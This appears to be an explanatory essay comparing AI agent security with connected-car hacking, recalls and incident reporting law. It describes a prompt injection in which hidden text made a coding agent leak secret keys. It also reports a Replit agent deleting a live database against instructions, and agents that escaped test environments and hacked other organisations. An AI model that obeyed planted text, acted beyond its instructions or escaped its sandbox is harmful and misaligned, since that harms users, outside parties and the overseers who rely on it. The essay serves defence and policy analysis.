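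An agent can also do harm with access it needs. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) gives the example of an agent that shares private data with the wrong outside tool. Similarly, permission to send email allows an agent to send a contract to a competitor as well as to a client.

Exceptions to security rules can also create weaknesses. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, required human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places, but its designers had exempted one that looked harmless. Researchers showed that text hidden in a code file could make the agent use that command to leak a developer's secret keys.

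Restricting each step of a task may be more practical. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025) recommends splitting up work so that no step combines the three things an attacker needs: access to private data, exposure to text from strangers and a way to send data out. CaMeL similarly gives no tools to the model that reads strangers' text.

Commercial pressure works against both kinds of limit. Kia's newer cars were more exposed than its older ones because they had more remote functions, and agents also become more attractive to buyers as they gain access to more accounts. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) found that four open-source agents each had only some of the available protections, and that combining these would make the agents safer "without novel research". A lack of science was therefore not the only obstacle, but this doesn't show that commercial pressure was the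 cause. There seems to be no study of whether companies loosen their agents' permissions over time.

A large customer such as a bank can insist on narrow permissions for the agents its staff use, much as Ruter could plan to cut its buses off from the manufacturer. But someone who buys one personal assistant has little choice but to accept the seller's settings.

### Faster repairs that remove less

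The clearest advantage that agents have over cars is that a company hosting its own model can change it for every customer within hours. In much the same way, carmakers quickly repaired the server flaws that Curry and Shah reported, but many Jeep owners had to wait for a software fix on a USB stick.

But retraining a model protects less reliably than the Jeep repairs did. When Sprint closed the Jeep's open port, the long-range attack stopped working, however the attacker worded his commands. The recall then fixed a specific flaw in the cars it reached. Retraining makes a model less likely to obey a planted instruction, but an attacker can try different wording. An update to a hosted agent can therefore reach every user and still leave all of them exposed to a small share of attacks.

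A central update also can't reach a model that customers run on their own computers, and it may be hard to install in a robot, vehicle or medical device. Morabito and Tatipamula point out that such machines stay in use for years or decades, while AI models change within days or weeks. Each change may also require new safety certification. This is a forecast about machines mostly still to come, but the pacemaker recall showed that new software can be a risk in itself when somebody depends on the device.

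One model can serve thousands of products, much as one supplier's radio or login software served several car brands. They all share the model's weaknesses and its repairs, and the developer may not see what goes wrong in them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that the developer, the cloud provider and the businesses that build on a model each see only some of the signs of an incident. It cites a study of AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 percent of incidents.

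### A stronger motive to attack

Connected cars have seen few attacks, and lack of profit explains much of this better than good defences do. That doesn't apply to AI agents, which handle email, files, passwords and payments that criminals already know how to turn into money. A thief has to travel to a car, but an attacker can reach an agent remotely. In this respect agents are more like the cameras and TV boxes that criminals hijacked in large numbers.

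Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, collected 487 public records of events involving AI agents and similar systems, disclosed from 2022 to September 2026. They separated real harm from demonstrations:

| Kind of event | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack outside research | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability reported responsibly | 199 | 2 |
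| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

The 110 attacks include cases other than hijacked agents, such as those in which the AI system was the target or a person acted on what it wrote. Still, attackers have caused real harm in dozens of cases involving AI systems, while there is no publicly confirmed case of criminals hijacking a moving car.

The registry can't show how often agents fail, because nobody knows how many ran without trouble. Its proportions also depend on who publishes incidents. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI agent itself acted, 24 percent involved real harm, but the share rises to 31 percent if we exclude the 75 records first reported by a single security website.

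AI agents can cause harm even when no one attacks them, so security is only part of the problem. In July 2025 a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions not to change anything. Kumar and colleagues found that InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents, would not detect such failures because every case involves an attacker.

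Criminals may still find people easier to deceive than agents, just as thieves found it easier to steal cars without immobilisers than to hack better-protected ones. That would delay attacks on agents, but the reward for attacking them grows as people give them more money and passwords to manage.

### AI tools that find flaws in old products

The Jeep attack took a lot of work, which protected drivers from less skilled attackers. AI may be removing some of that protection. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find vulnerabilities and turn them into working attacks without expert guidance. Some of the flaws it found were in operating systems, where thousands of developers had missed them. Anthropic released the model only to a limited number of companies.

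Schneier on Security's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* calls the model a real but incremental step. It argues that AI will probably help defenders more than attackers for phones, browsers and major internet services, because these are easy to update. But cars, fridges, electrical transformers and lampposts are also online, and not all of them will be patched in time. The post warns of a possible "few years of constant hacks" before security catches up. It recommends putting equipment that can't be patched behind a restrictive firewall that can be updated.

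It is uncertain how much AI will speed up attacks on cars. According to the post, today's models excel at finding flaws in source code, but suppliers keep much of the code in cars secret. Attackers may also need a real vehicle to learn what each message does. The secrecy of the code would also hinder carmakers that wanted to use AI to check the parts they buy. AI will make counts of reported flaws even harder to interpret.

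AI companies have also recently discovered weaknesses in cryptography. The White House and six companies repeated the government's view that these weaknesses "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. If a later discovery undermined the digital signatures that protect car updates, carmakers would have to replace those signatures, and some older cars might be unable to receive the new software.

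### What the public finds out

Vehicle recalls are listed in a public register, but there is no equivalent for AI agents. Governments have begun to require AI developers to report incidents, but many dangerous flaws would not have to be reported, and the public may learn little from the reports.

California's SB 53 covers frontier models, meaning the most capable ones. Their developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. As Sidhu and colleagues explain, the definition covers:

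- death or injury after someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves
- death or injury after a developer loses control of a model
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- certain cases, outside tests designed to provoke it, in which a model deceives its developer and materially increases catastrophic risk

A hijacked agent emptying someone's bank account would probably not count under this definition, which New York also adopted. The EU's AI Act covers serious harm to people, property or the environment, serious disruption of infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. It sets reporting deadlines of 2 to 15 days but also leaves out near misses. NHTSA could ask for the Jeep recall even though no criminal had used the flaw, but an equally alarming demonstration on an agent might not have to be reported to anyone.

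Developers file their reports to California confidentially, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that the state's public records law does not cover these reports. Johnson (2025) reported for the news site CalMatters that the state will publish its own report starting in 2027 but will not identify the models. A business choosing an agent will therefore be unable to check the model behind it in California's report the way a driver can look up a recall.

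Confidentiality can encourage people to report mistakes. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites NASA's aviation reporting system, which collects confidential accounts of safety problems. But aviation also has public accident investigations, so confidential reports are not its only source of information.

Investigators would also need better records than were available from the Jeep. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), which draws on 23 experts, adds that reports should describe an agent's autonomy, memory, delegated tasks and interactions with other agents. The experts warned that such reports could leak confidential information and that attackers could target the reporting system.

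On 3 December 2026 the White House announced that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The companies also agreed to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim for an independent board committee to review compliance by the same date. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Unlike the authorities that approve cars under UN Regulation 155, an auditor hired under a voluntary pledge cannot keep a product off the market.

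European regulators have more power. In October the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had left their test environments and hacked other organisations. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) described this as the first test of how the EU's AI rules are enforced. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could begin in December or slip to January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

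The European Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales under the AI Act, but the Act exempts research, and legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers incidents that happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. If the exemption applies, the Act would offer little protection to outside companies that an agent attacks during a test, even though the attack harms them as much as one by a finished product would.

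### Six questions to ask about an assurance

The table applies six questions to two assurances. The first is Elon Musk's July 2017 statement that intruders who got into a Tesla could not take control of its motor or brakes. The second is the six AI companies' promise to announce controls "to ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways".

| Question | Tesla's motor and brakes, 2017 | AI models' access to other systems, 2026 |
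|---|---|---|
| Which attacker? | Someone already inside the car's systems | Not specified; no outsider directed the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face |
| Which parts of the system? | The motor and brakes | "Critical areas", without a detailed list |
| Who tested it? | Musk cited no test; Keen Security Lab reported bypassing a key protection 12 days later | Outside auditors are to monitor model safety |
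| How many attempts? | Not stated | Not stated |
| How do fixes arrive? | Over the air; most active cars had the fix when Keen announced its result | Developers can update hosted models centrally, but the announcement set no deadline for repairs |
| What happens on failure? | A button would return control to passengers and cut the link to Tesla's servers, but Musk did not explain how it would work | No specific response announced |

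Musk's claim was specific enough for outsiders to test. The companies' promise is still too vague to test, but they have until 31 December to announce a roadmap for their controls. Anthropic's November 2025 report on test attacks against its browser agent is already more specific, because it describes the attacker and the number of attempts.

The roadmaps should specify whether the controls treat the model itself as a possible attacker, and what happens when a control fails. Miller recommended that a car warn the driver and take protective action by itself when it detects an attack. An agent could similarly stop work, preserve its records and alert its user.
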